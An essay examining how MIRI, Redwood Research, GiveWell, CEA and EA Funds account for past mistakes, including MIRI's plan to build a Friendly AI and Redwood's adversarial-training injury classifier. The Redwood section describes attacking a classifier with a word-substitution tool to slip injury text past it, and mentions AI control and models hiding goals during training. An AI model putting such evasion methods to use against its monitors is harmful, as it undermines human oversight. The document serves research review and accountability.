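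Soares also acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback from visitors and raise money, and he expected these drawbacks to be "substantial". *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that MIRI's campaign, about a year later, raised $601,120 of its $1 million goal. MIRI offered eight possible reasons for the shortfall and said that it did not know their relative importance. Several were outside its control, such as low cryptocurrency prices and changes to US tax law. Others resulted from its own decisions, including the secrecy, which several donors had complained about, and its past advice to supporters to give sooner rather than later.

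That list is much less self-serving than the average shareholder letter. MIRI even wrote that some of its earlier fundraisers had done well partly by chance, because their totals depended on a few large donors, many of whom gave only once or sporadically.

Nobody at MIRI applied the same scrutiny to secrecy's effect on the research. Soares had predicted in 2018 that the policy would bring "a significant net speed-up". Two years later he abandoned the programme partly because it was too slow, and neither he nor Bourgon asked whether the policy had contributed. It may not have, but MIRI had itself said that secrecy could do damage by cutting researchers off from outside feedback, so if that happened, it would be hard to call the result bad luck.

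An independent expert would need to see the theory and the code to choose between Soares's three causes. Redwood Research, by contrast, published its own disappointing result, so readers could examine the experiment as well as the explanation. MIRI's case for secrecy is also weaker for ideas that have failed, because publishing them is less likely to help anyone build dangerous AI and could save other researchers from repeating the attempt. MIRI could answer that some of its staff still hoped to make the ideas work, but the December 2020 statement included no plan to release the ideas if those staff gave up on them.

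### Later retellings

By January 2024, Bourgon was MIRI's chief executive, and its priority had shifted from research to policy and communications. When he explained the change, he quoted Soares's 2020 verdict word for word. He did not say which of the three causes was right, or whether anyone had tried to find out.

However, the emphasis had shifted to the field as a whole. Bourgon wrote that it had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most other researchers were working on the wrong problems or assuming the hard parts away. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. This account makes the 2017 programme one example of a general failure and leaves the difficulty of the problem as the main explanation. That explanation suits MIRI's new strategy better than blaming its management would, because a problem too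 hard for anyone to solve soon is a reason for governments to stop the race to superintelligence. But MIRI's leaders had thought alignment was extremely hard long before they had a policy strategy to justify. Bourgon also printed a dissent from a colleague who believed that research was still what MIRI did best.

In December 2025, when MIRI was raising money again, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which of its failures had been justifiable given what it knew at the time. A MIRI employee, stressing that this was a personal opinion, answered that "the research push of 2020/2021" had been "absolutely the right bet" even though it led to essentially nothing. The employee described it as an ambitious project, involving many people, for a speculative idea that could have been amazing.

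It isn't clear which project this was. The description fits the 2017 programme, and MIRI's team and spending were at their largest in 2020. But the dates don't fit, since Soares and Yudkowsky had stopped focusing on that programme by the end of 2020. According to Bourgon, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 mostly looking for new plans, talking to other researchers and supporting its older programmes on a smaller scale, and he mentioned no new project of that size. The employee may have misremembered the dates or meant something that MIRI never announced, so the remark is weak evidence of what MIRI now thinks about the 2017 programme.

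The employee's account is more useful as an example of how someone at MIRI explains failure. The employee judged the result more harshly than Soares did, but was kinder about the decision. Judging a decision separately from its result is good practice, but the employee named no project that had been a bad bet, and called the other two examples, MIRI's earlier theoretical research and its 2025 book, "slam dunks".

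In support, the employee wrote that when people at MIRI give a project a certain chance of working out, they seem to be "pretty calibrated". People are well calibrated if, for example, things they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Evidence of this would strongly support the view that a failed project had been a reasonable bet. The employee gave no figures, but MIRI published some forecasts during the 2017 programme.

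| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Secrecy will make it harder to raise money. | The 2019 fundraiser fell about 40% short, and several donors objected to secrecy. |
| 2018 | The new research will not "die soon". | Its leaders stopped focusing on it within about two years. |
| 2018 | MIRI will spend $4.4 million to $5.5 million in 2019. | It spent about $6 million. |
| May 2019 | MIRI will most likely have made six to eight hires by the end of 2019. | It had added eight research staff. |
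| December 2019 | More exciting results will come "before too long". | A year later, the project had "largely failed". |
| December 2019 | MIRI will spend $6.4 million to $7.4 million in 2020. | It spent about $7.7 million, largely because of the pandemic. |

MIRI's forecasts about hiring and the drawbacks of secrecy were right, but both of its forecasts about the research itself, which matter most here, were too optimistic. Six forecasts without probabilities are far too few to measure calibration, and forecasts that MIRI kept private may have been better. But the public record does not support the claim that MIRI knew how risky its research was.

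### The plan to build superintelligence

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its founders assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003. In autobiographical essays published in 2008, he described how he had come to hold the assumption and blamed his own reasoning. This is a rare case of a leader admitting that a plan was a mistake when it was made, even though it did no harm, since the institute never came close to building anything dangerous.

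Yudkowsky still wanted the institute to build superintelligence, but now he wanted it to be a "Friendly AI", his term for one that was safe and beneficial. In a video that was online by 2011, he said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that the institute would do it. MIRI's formal purpose had become more cautious by 2013, when its bylaws said it would build such a system itself only "as necessary".

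Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of the institute in 2012. He argued that even an AI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous, and that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI that would work as a tool without pursuing its own goals. He also thought the institute had been badly run. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, largely accepted the criticism of its past management, while Yudkowsky wrote a rebuttal of the argument about tools. Muehlhauser had taken over only the year before, so the errors he conceded were mostly other people's, and he could fix them. Research on attribution would predict this response, but an honest new director of a badly run organization would also respond this way.

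The most detailed case against the plan came much later. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, who had debated AI strategy with Yudkowsky's circle since at least 2004, expected a defender to say that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so it was worth a try in case it was easy. Dai replied that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, for five reasons:

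- MIRI intended to rely on its own answers to disputed philosophical questions, such as what makes a moral claim true.
- A small team could not be sure of finding every hidden safety problem. If it was careful it would never switch the AI on, which made the plan pointless, and if it went ahead anyway, the plan was reckless.
- Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world.
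- Most people would have objected if they had known about the plan.
- The plan would predictably inspire competitors, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and make it harder to argue for a pause.

Dai's first four reasons don't depend on anything people learned later about the difficulty of alignment, which protects them from hindsight bias. The claim about competitors is more exposed to it, because Dai needed to show that a race looked predictable before DeepMind and OpenAI existed. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had tried to get a Friendly AI built and, separately, had told many people how important superintelligence would be. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard about AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. This suggests that the publicity influenced DeepMind more than MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI did. The commenter guessed that DeepMind's founders never saw MIRI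 as a serious competitor.

The same commenter objected more broadly that listing the plan's faults proves little if every alternative was worse. If somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway, a larger and more democratic project might have taken most of the same risks. Dai preferred to delay AI and meanwhile use methods such as embryo selection to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, who could then work on the problem. The commenter doubted that this would help, because today's geniuses mostly do not work on AI safety, and more of them would also speed up dangerous research.

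Other commenters disputed whether the plan had existed in the form Dai described. Dai had originally written that MIRI wanted an AI that would "take over the world", but changed this after two people objected. One commenter had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and MIRI's plan had always seemed to them to be to make progress on alignment, build up a research field and improve the judgment of important decision makers. But after rereading the old discussions, this commenter was more convinced that people in MIRI's circle had debated whether to build the AI themselves. Others thought MIRI had switched around 2014 to 2016 to a more limited idea, an AI that would carry out one decisive task to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Nobody in the discussion replied on MIRI's behalf.

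A central disagreement was whether MIRI would have known when to stop. A commenter argued that a team could try to solve alignment and not build the AI if it failed. Dai thought a small, secretive team in a hurry would be too likely to fool itself. Cryptographers have published security proofs for methods that others broke years later because the proofs rested on false assumptions, even though cryptographers have far more outside reviewers than MIRI would have had. Dai also considered Yudkowsky overconfident, citing his claim to have solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean.

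The 2017 programme is some evidence in MIRI's favour on this point, because Soares and Yudkowsky stopped and said so when results did not come. But that programme plainly wasn't working. Dai worried about a design that seemed to work but had a flaw nobody had noticed, and nothing in MIRI's history tests how its leaders would have handled that.

Dai has good evidence that at least part of the case against the plan was available to MIRI's leaders at the time. In 2004, Dai suggested that the institute might do more good by publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring ways to increase human intelligence. Almost any plan has critics, though, and people are more likely to remember the ones who turned out to be right. One commenter gave Dai credit for the early warning but did not think it reflected very badly on Yudkowsky, who had acknowledged that Dai's approach might be better.

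Dai wrote that everyone was lucky that MIRI's ideas for a safe AI fell far short, because ideas that almost worked could have destroyed the world. If Dai is right, the plan was a mistake when MIRI adopted it and turned out well because it failed. MIRI's leaders, however, may remember it mainly as a plan they couldn't carry out.

### Older and newer errors

MIRI's verdicts on its past plans have generally been harsher the older the plan, with one gap.

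| Plan | Later verdict from MIRI or its staff |
|---|---|
| Speed up superintelligence (2000 to about 2003) | Yudkowsky was "completely wrong" about the assumption behind it. |
| Build a Friendly AI itself (from about 2003) | None in MIRI's 2024 history of its strategy |
| Find an alternative to gradient descent (2017 to 2020) | It "largely failed", for unknown reasons. |
| "Research push of 2020/2021" | It was "absolutely the right bet", according to one employee. |

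This is roughly what one would expect from self-interest, but the people involved have hardly changed. Yudkowsky was still one of MIRI's leaders when he called his own earlier belief completely wrong, so he wasn't blaming a predecessor. That belief was also easier to judge, because argument alone is enough to see that intelligence does not guarantee morality, whereas the theory behind the 2017 programme might still be correct.

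In his 2024 summary of MIRI's history, Bourgon described the early attempt to speed up AI, the turn to alignment around 2003, the building of communities and new fields of study from 2006 to 2012, and theoretical research from 2013. He did not say that MIRI had intended to build a superintelligence. MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal left out even the early attempt to speed up AI. It described MIRI's main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as research to make it possible to build superintelligence safely.

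MIRI may have left the plan out to keep its history short, or because its leaders don't regard the plan as an error. But the plan would have been awkward to mention, because by 2024 MIRI was asking governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which it had once hoped to build itself. The plan was also relevant, since MIRI could have explained from experience how well-meaning people talk themselves into such a project. Dai remarked that the plan had been common knowledge on the forum LessWrong 12 years earlier, and that showing it had existed now took hard-to-find evidence.

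Time may explain some of the pattern. Yudkowsky published his essays about five years after he changed his mind, and people often need that long to see clearly why they were wrong. Six years after the 2017 programme ended, MIRI has still not said publicly which of Soares's three explanations was right.

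## Redwood Research on a result it had oversold

Redwood Research's first big project, an attempt to build an extremely reliable text filter, fell well short of its goal. Redwood's May 2022 announcement made it sound like a success, and four months later the project's leader publicly corrected that impression. Redwood had released its data and trained models, so outsiders can check much more of its explanation than of MIRI's.

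### The plan and the results

The project began in August 2021. A month later, *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) described its aims. A single bad action by a powerful enough future AI system could be a catastrophe, so behaving well on average won't be enough. Redwood chose a harmless stand-in for this problem, in which one language model would continue pieces of fan fiction and a second would block any continuation where somebody got hurt. The first goal was a filter so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of getting an injury past it. Once the team knew of no remaining failures, it would offer a bounty to anyone who found one.

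The main method was adversarial training. Engineers train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, on ordinary examples. People or programs acting as adversaries then search for inputs that it gets wrong. The engineers add these to the training data with the correct answers, train the classifier again, and repeat. They hope it will learn to handle dangerous cases that rarely appear in ordinary data, but it may only learn to spot the adversaries' habits.

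Ziegler, Nix and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). The first model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The classifier estimated the probability of an injury, defined as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. The filter blocked any sentence rated above roughly 0.2%, a threshold strict enough to block about a quarter of harmless sentences too.

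Contractors attacked the classifier by writing examples by hand, and the team used another language model to paraphrase the examples that worked. The contractors then got a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
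| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in random text, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of the filter's output with an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |

Doubling the time is a real improvement, but the filter is still far from unbeatable. If each further round of training doubled the time, Redwood would need seven more rounds before a contractor with the tool took a full working week to find a failure. Later doublings would probably be harder than the first.

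The classifier was already very reliable on random text before any adversarial training, largely because the filter was so strict. The test was also too small to detect an improvement. Even if the classifier had missed nothing after adversarial training, compared with two misses before it, two equally good classifiers would produce that result by chance a quarter of the time.

### Three separate admissions

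Redwood's announcement gave the 13 and 26 minutes and warned that the error bars on the failure rates were large, but its emphasis overstated the result. It presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of an AI that behaves well in training while hiding other goals. It also said finding a failure cost about $8 with the tool and about $10,000 by checking random text, which made the tool look about a thousand times cheaper. One reader objected that people deliberately looking for failures would easily beat random checking even without a tool. Redwood agreed and compared contractors with and without the tool. The times in the final paper imply that the tool made them only 1.5 to 1.7 times faster.

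Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, worked on alignment at OpenAI before leading Redwood's adversarial training team (AXRP, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, 2022). In September 2022 he published a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the username dmz. He admitted that the method had worked less well than Redwood hoped, that the team had made poor choices, and that the announcement had been misleading.

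Ziegler's evidence about the method went beyond the paper's. With the tool, Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, needed only about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The classifier had also learned little from the attacks. When Ziegler relaxed the strict threshold to 50%, it classified over 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' rewrites as harmless, though labellers had marked 79% of the rewrites in the training set as describing injuries. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing the style of the attacks.

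He then listed choices that might explain the weak results, and what Redwood could have done differently:

- The team told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases. It could have rewarded them for the most blatant injuries.
- It retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools, so many of them reused the same tricks. Frequent retraining in small batches would have forced them to find new ones.
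- It counted subtle injuries, which a small model could miss simply because it misunderstood the story. A narrower task, in which only a capable model could write the forbidden text, would have been closer to the catastrophes Redwood worried about.

Redwood was bluntest about the announcement. Ziegler called its tone "too positive" and regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". Redwood added a note saying so at the top of the original post. The misleading tone was a failure of honesty, and the weak results don't excuse it, because Redwood could have described them accurately from the start.

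The admission about poor choices softens the admission about the method, because if the team ran the project badly, its disappointing results are weak evidence about whether adversarial training can work. Ziegler drew roughly this conclusion. He thought the project showed that nobody should expect robustness "easily", meaning while making lots of mistakes, but that it gave little evidence about what better execution might achieve. The reasoning is sound, but it also suited a team that wanted to continue with adversarial training. Ziegler labelled his explanation "informed speculation", and Redwood did not test it by running the project again. When a reader asked why not, he answered that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks.

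### What Redwood could have known

Shlegeris wrote his 2021 plan before anyone knew the result, so hindsight bias cannot have affected it. The plan shows that Redwood had already noticed one of the problems in Ziegler's list. Shlegeris distinguished between an AI that does harm on purpose and one that fails to understand what it has written. He did not intend to count it as a failure if the model writing the story had not understood that somebody was hurt, though he admitted that he didn't know how to define this exactly. The paper's definition of injury had no such exemption. A year after the plan, Ziegler said the project should have been built around much the same distinction.

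The plan's second step was to train a single model to write safe text without a filter. Redwood later decided this step was unimportant and dropped it. In the retrospective, Ziegler proposed making such a model the end product, though for a different reason from the one in the plan.

Redwood could probably have foreseen these mistakes, or at least should have settled its doubts before hiring contractors to write thousands of examples. The instructions to contractors were less clearly a foreseeable mistake. Ziegler wrote that "of course" they had produced borderline examples, but problems with incentives often look obvious only afterwards. Still, the team read the examples for months and could have changed the instructions in response.

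### Later accounts from Redwood's leaders

Redwood's leaders did not explain why they had oversold the result until January 2026, when they released *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a four-hour conversation about the organization's history. In it, Shlegeris and Greenblatt were much harsher about the project than Ziegler had been. Shlegeris said it had gone "surprisingly badly" and had little influence. He had asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether it had helped with the company's later work on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Perez told him it hadn't helped much. The later work used similar ideas, so Shlegeris could easily have claimed credit.

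According to Shlegeris, Redwood felt pressure in 2022 to "project strength and project competence". It was competing for staff with Anthropic, which he thought was pitching itself to recruits dishonestly, and he felt he had to compete on the same terms. He called this foolish and said he regretted it. His explanation fits the announcement, which ended by inviting readers to work at Redwood. He put some of the blame on Anthropic, which wasn't there to answer, but he didn't use its behaviour as an excuse for his own. He also said he hadn't been very involved in how Redwood presented the paper.

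He added that Redwood corrected itself after "a bunch of people yelled at us", and that the most helpful critic was Holden Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board and helped lead Open Philanthropy. Ziegler had thanked Karnofsky for feedback on the retrospective but had not said that criticism prompted it. The correction was still honest, but it is weaker evidence of candour than an unprompted one would have been. Because Karnofsky helped lead its main funder, Redwood would probably have risked more by defending the announcement than by correcting it.

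The two men described other errors that outsiders could not easily have forced them to admit:

- Redwood should have expected to do badly at its first project of this kind, and begun with one that took about a month.
- It planned to double its technical staff every six months, and had about 20 people by mid-2022, including interns. By late 2023 it was down to four full-time staff, and it later shrank to just Shlegeris and Greenblatt. Shlegeris called the growth plan "foolish", but thought the reasons for it were not crazy when money and talented recruits were plentiful.
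- It moved many people into interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Shlegeris now thinks that Redwood should basically not have done it.

Greenblatt put many of the interpretability errors down to "generically not being very good researchers". He said that their instincts about how to run research and when to give up were bad, and that reading the right advice would not have fixed this. Few leaders say this about themselves while they are still in charge, and the explanation gives funders no easy remedy. It is easier to admit after a success, though, and by then Redwood had published well-known work on AI control, meaning ways to prevent harm even from an AI that is trying to cause it. But Shlegeris said that the first control project went so quickly partly because "we just got really lucky" with an experimental setting that was easy to study.

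Both the praise and the blame come from two colleagues interviewing each other about events up to four years earlier. An AI edited the transcript for clarity and people only spot-checked it, so the exact wording is also slightly uncertain.

### Outside critics

In 2023, pseudonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the project's failure was entirely unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had tried and failed for almost a decade to make AI models robust to attack. If they were right, Redwood was mistaken to choose the project in the first place. Thomas replied that Redwood had reviewed the literature beforehand, including the papers the critics listed, and had consulted experts. He agreed that Redwood had made important mistakes but disputed that it had misunderstood the field.

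The paper cites much of this earlier work, so the team knew of it by 2022, but the citations don't show what the team had read before August 2021. Even if Thomas is right, his reply only partly helps Redwood. A team that knew of a decade of failures had more reason to begin with the small, cheap project that Shlegeris later wished for. Shlegeris was also still calling the result surprising in the podcast, so Redwood may have read the literature without lowering its expectations enough.

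A researcher the critics had named replied that their way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on. Earlier failures show that success was unlikely, but unlikely goals can be worth pursuing. Redwood's task also differed from most earlier work because Redwood could accept blocking many harmless sentences to catch nearly every harmful one.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had asked under the announcement whether the project had really worked, since the effort needed to beat the classifier had only doubled. In a later review, he called the project reasonable, praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results, and said he thought it had not made a similar error since. Habryka had given feedback on a draft of the retrospective, so he wasn't a fully independent judge. Another reader thought Ziegler might now be too harsh on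 the work. That may be true at least of his statement that adversarial training "didn't reduce the random failure rate", because the test could not have shown whether it did.

### What a reader can check

Ziegler and colleagues published download links for the attack examples, the trained classifiers and the model that wrote the stories. A reader who can program can check whether the classifier gives Thomas's sentence about the exploding eyes a score of 0.10%, or try to find new sentences that it misclassifies. The paper also lists every injury the classifiers missed in the random test, so readers can judge how serious those failures were. One miss was a remark that someone "didn't look so good" the last time the speaker saw him, which might only mean he had been drunk.

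The paper also discloses errors that outsiders would have struggled to find. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers, they could not mark test examples as "Unsure", so many borderline attacks counted as injuries. Fifteen rewrites based on validation examples had also leaked into the training data, though the team found that this did not change its results. Ziegler and colleagues presented the paper in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, whose reviewers had examined the research but not the blog post in which Redwood had overstated the result.

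The released files are not enough to determine whether different instructions or more frequent retraining would have produced a robust classifier. Someone would have to run the project again, and Redwood said in 2022 that its code worked only on its own systems. Readers also have only Redwood's account of why the announcement was so positive, what Karnofsky told the team, and when Redwood's leaders first realized how weak the results were. Shlegeris says that in late 2021 they thought the project had gone "pretty well", which he now considers premature. Redwood has not published internal messages from the months before the announcement, which would show whether they still believed that in May 2022.

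## Where public mistakes pages came from, and what an outside audit found

Redwood's leaders corrected one announcement about one project, while other organizations keep a mistakes page and add to it for years. Two global poverty charities started early: GiveWell, which evaluates other charities, and Engineers Without Borders Canada, which sends volunteers to development projects in Africa. The practice then spread through effective altruism, including to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA's work is much broader than AI safety, but it shares people and funders with AI safety organizations, and it long housed 80,000 Hours, which has its own mistakes page. CEA's page is especially informative because an outsider has compared it in detail with the public record.

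### Two early models

In December 2007, GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted their new charity in comments on many blogs without properly saying who they were. In a smaller number of comments and emails, they deliberately hid their identities. GiveWell apologized, told its donors, and published the penalties its board imposed, along with the audio of the board meeting. In the 2015 version of its mistakes page, GiveWell listed this episode first and called the founders' actions wrong.

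GiveWell had little choice but to admit the misconduct, which had already made many people hostile to it. But it has kept the entry ever since, so donors who never heard of the episode can still read about it, and it has made the wording harsher. In 2015, GiveWell noted that the founders "did use our real first names". By December 2024, it had replaced this with an admission that they had not given their full names or mentioned their connection to the charity.

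GiveWell also rewarded other charities for candour. In a blog post from around 2010, it told them that the simplest way to improve their rating was to disclose a failure, and said it tried to meet the same standard itself. GiveWell (2010) commended Engineers Without Borders for publishing its failure reports, though it had not reviewed the charity's work in depth.

Engineers Without Borders Canada's failure reports began without management's knowledge. In 2008, a handful of volunteers in Africa wrote up their own failures and handed out copies at the annual meeting, which is how the chief executive, George Roter, found out. Roter tells the story in the *2012 Failure Report* (2012), where volunteers and staff sign their own accounts. One volunteer describes how a student chapter lost a $6,000-a-year sponsor because nobody was responsible for renewing the contract.

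Ashley Good, who wrote the foreword, said the report attracted staff and funders who valued risk-taking, and that its stories were partly meant to show the "strength and resilience" of the people involved. But Good called it "its own failure" as a tool for learning, because similar problems recurred every year and publishing a story did not mean anyone would act on it. The reports could also be easier on managers than on volunteers. In Engineers Without Borders Canada's *2017 Failure Report* (2018), five of the eight stories came from local chapters and only one from staff.

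### What gets onto a page

GiveWell requires the charities it funds to discuss their failures openly, and says it expects the same of itself. Its current page, last updated in November 2025, lists 43 mistakes. GiveWell says it tries to include mistakes that may have affected its decisions, were preventable, and taught it lessons that led to real changes. These criteria exclude bad luck, but they also exclude problems with no known remedy, such as a lasting weakness in someone's judgment. However, GiveWell says it has tried especially hard to include mistakes that might make donors reconsider giving.

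GiveWell's mistakes page leaves out missteps that mainly hurt its own productivity or growth, which explains most of the entries that have disappeared. Of the 12 "major issues" listed in 2015, six are gone and one has moved to "smaller issues". The missing six include the months GiveWell spent on a report about equality of opportunity in America, which it came to think had little value. But GiveWell also dropped an entry about grant applications that had burdened charities, and it kept one about its delay in hiring an economist, even though the delay mainly slowed its own research. Readers can see these changes because GiveWell links to old versions of the page.

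Other organizations count different things as mistakes. The Sentience Institute, a research group whose page was inspired by those of GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, includes decisions that look like mistakes only in hindsight. One of its 2018 entries is giving a TEDx talk a title that did badly in search results. In *Our blunders*, the Happier Lives Institute admits a more serious mistake, recommending a charity with more confidence than its analysis justified.

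CEA gives three reasons for its own page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we’ve made*. It wants to acknowledge how its mistakes affected other people, to inform readers about problems they may have noticed, and to help them judge whether its remedies are adequate. It also says what may be missing:

- errors from its early years, before its current staff arrived
- most errors that affected only its own staff
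- many of the ways in which its projects were inefficient or "suboptimal"
- errors at two former projects, Giving What We Can and EA Funds, outside the period from 2016 to 2020.

CEA advises readers to also look at its work directly, "rather than just taking our word for things". It last updated the page in January 2024 and now labels it as not actively maintained, so the lack of newer entries doesn't mean CEA has made no mistakes since.

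### How CEA explains its mistakes

A typical entry on CEA's mistakes page gives the dates of a problem, explains it under the heading "How we fell short", and then describes the current status or the steps CEA took to improve. GiveWell uses almost the same headings. The format suits errors that have a remedy, since every entry has to include a follow-up.

CEA, for example, publicly committed to a large 2016 conference, sold few tickets after problems with its email system, and then promoted the event too hard. It now calls some of its messages dishonest. Staff invented deadlines and sent emails that appeared to come from people who had not checked the text. CEA says it should never have committed to a particular number of attendees. That commitment explains why staff felt pressure to sell tickets, but not why they chose to deceive people. CEA's "Current status" section begins by reporting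 that the staff involved have left.

CEA's entry on the Pareto Fellowship, a 2016 summer programme for students and people early in their careers, reports that some applicants found the interviews unprofessional and deeply uncomfortable. Leverage Research (an outside group) and its sister organization provided the building and much of the teaching, which some participants had not expected. A staff member leading the programme also appeared to plan a romantic relationship with a participant. CEA attributes these problems to its leaders not supervising their American staff closely enough. It adds that neither the staff who ran the programme nor their managers still work there, mostly for unrelated reasons. CEA also admits that it never delivered the detailed review of the programme it had promised.

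CEA has changed its explanation for a third problem, a drop in the number of people joining Giving What We Can after the two organizations merged in 2016. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities. In its review of 2017, CEA attributed the slowdown to its decision to present the pledge as a serious lifetime commitment, which made the slowdown sound like the result of a principled choice. CEA now says that it gave the project too little staff time, and that this probably reduced both pledges and donations. The person mainly responsible for the project already had a full-time job at CEA. Both explanations could be partly right, but CEA admits neglecting the project only in the later one.

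Elsewhere on the page, CEA mostly blames having too many projects, too few staff, and too much optimism about what those staff could do. These are all internal causes rather than bad luck. They are also mostly fixable or in the past, as one would expect if self-interest had influenced which causes CEA named. In at least one clear exception, CEA names Julia Wise, who was still its contact person for confidential complaints, as having accidentally broken confidentiality twice.

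### What the audit found

In September 2022, an anonymous member of the effective altruism community posted a long evaluation of CEA's community-building work on the Effective Altruism Forum, as an entry in a contest for criticism of the movement. The auditor compared what CEA had announced for each project with what happened, relying almost entirely on public posts and CEA's website. Staff from CEA and two of its former projects commented on drafts without knowing who wrote them.

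The auditor was looking for problems and had no access to CEA's internal data. The auditor also stressed that many of the worst failures happened before the managers at the time took charge. One person who had helped run a criticized project thought the tone was unfair, but agreed that the project had failed and should have ended with a public explanation.

The auditor judged that CEA's page understated the number, seriousness and duration of its mistakes. The page omitted some large ones. In 2018 and 2019, two CEA programmes gave out about $2 million of the roughly $6 million CEA had planned. An earlier programme, EA Ventures, tried to match new projects with funders. It attracted about 100 applications but directed only about $100,000 to projects, and CEA closed it without a public review. The table compares the auditor's description of earlier versions of the page with the current page.

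| Problem | Earlier versions, according to the auditor | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| CEA ran too many projects. | A problem only until 2016 | A problem from 2016 to 2020 |
| EA Grants, which funded individuals, did not reopen when promised. | One missed date in February 2018 | Missed dates "several times during 2018" |
| CEA neglected Giving What We Can. | Only minor consequences | Probably fewer pledges and donations |
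| Community Building Grants paid out less than planned. | Missing | Included |
| EA Grants paid out less than planned. | Missing | Missing |
| EA Ventures moved little money. | Missing | Missing |

CEA was also slow to list errors that others had already described publicly. Applicants described the Pareto Fellowship interviews on the forum in 2018, but CEA did not add them to its page until 2020. It added Leverage's role in January 2022, after a former Leverage member published a disturbing account of life there and a forum user asked why the page didn't mention Leverage.

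The auditor also found that CEA had listed some problems as solved before they were. CEA said that EA Funds, which lets donors leave the choice of grants to experts, had failed to send donors regular updates until 2019, but the auditor, who was a donor, was still getting them only sporadically in 2022. The auditor called the page "worse than nothing" because it could make CEA look open to criticism without giving readers an accurate picture. The auditor suggested that CEA overhaul the page or take it down.

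### CEA's reply

Max Dalton, then CEA's executive director, thanked the auditor and did not dispute the main facts. CEA had already added many of the problems to its mistakes page by the time the evaluation appeared, and it later linked to the evaluation there. Dalton said that CEA had not known about some of the older problems, which is plausible because it had five leaders between 2016 and 2019.

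CEA left other problems out on purpose. Dalton thought that some of what the auditor called mistakes was merely "suboptimal". He also said that EA Funds had solved its problems by about the time it became independent of CEA, and that they returned only afterwards. Distinguishing mistakes from inefficiency is reasonable, and spending less than planned can be wise if the applications are poor. But CEA had repeatedly told people that a large round of grants was coming, and some of them made plans around it. CEA admits to missing the dates but not to how far its grants fell short of the plan, which it has known at least since the auditor pointed it out.

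Dalton and the auditor disagreed more fundamentally about who should be able to check CEA's work. Dalton argued that CEA's board and funders already examined it closely, and that writing public evaluations would take up staff time for little benefit. He declined to publish an internal review of EA Grants, reasoning that other funders would learn little from such a flawed programme. The auditor answered that CEA had just learned about several of its errors from a stranger using public information.

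An episode from 2018 weakens Dalton's case. Nick Beckstead was then a CEA trustee and also handled Open Philanthropy's grant to CEA. That spring, he advised people with small projects to apply to EA Grants, which was accepting applicants only by referral. If Beckstead did not know this, insiders were not always well informed either. CEA's board has become more active since then.

Dalton also said that CEA now tries to avoid making public commitments about its plans. This should lead to fewer broken promises on its mistakes page, but it will not help outsiders who need to know what CEA plans to do.

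### An outsider grades the grants

Nuño Sempere, another outsider, tried to grade an organization's decisions without starting from a list that the organization had written. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere looked up what had become of the grants the fund made in two rounds at least two years earlier.

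| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere was a little disappointed by what he called a success rate of 30% to 40%, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. But in his own table, 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received about 41% of the money. The success rate is 48% if every grant in the table's last row failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere's follow-up enquiries suggest that the true rate is somewhere in between, because some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

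Sempere deliberately kept the review quick, relying mostly on brief web searches. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest. He also kept most of his individual verdicts private to avoid hurting grantees who had taken reasonable risks, so readers can't check the totals. One of the two verdicts he published concerns a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

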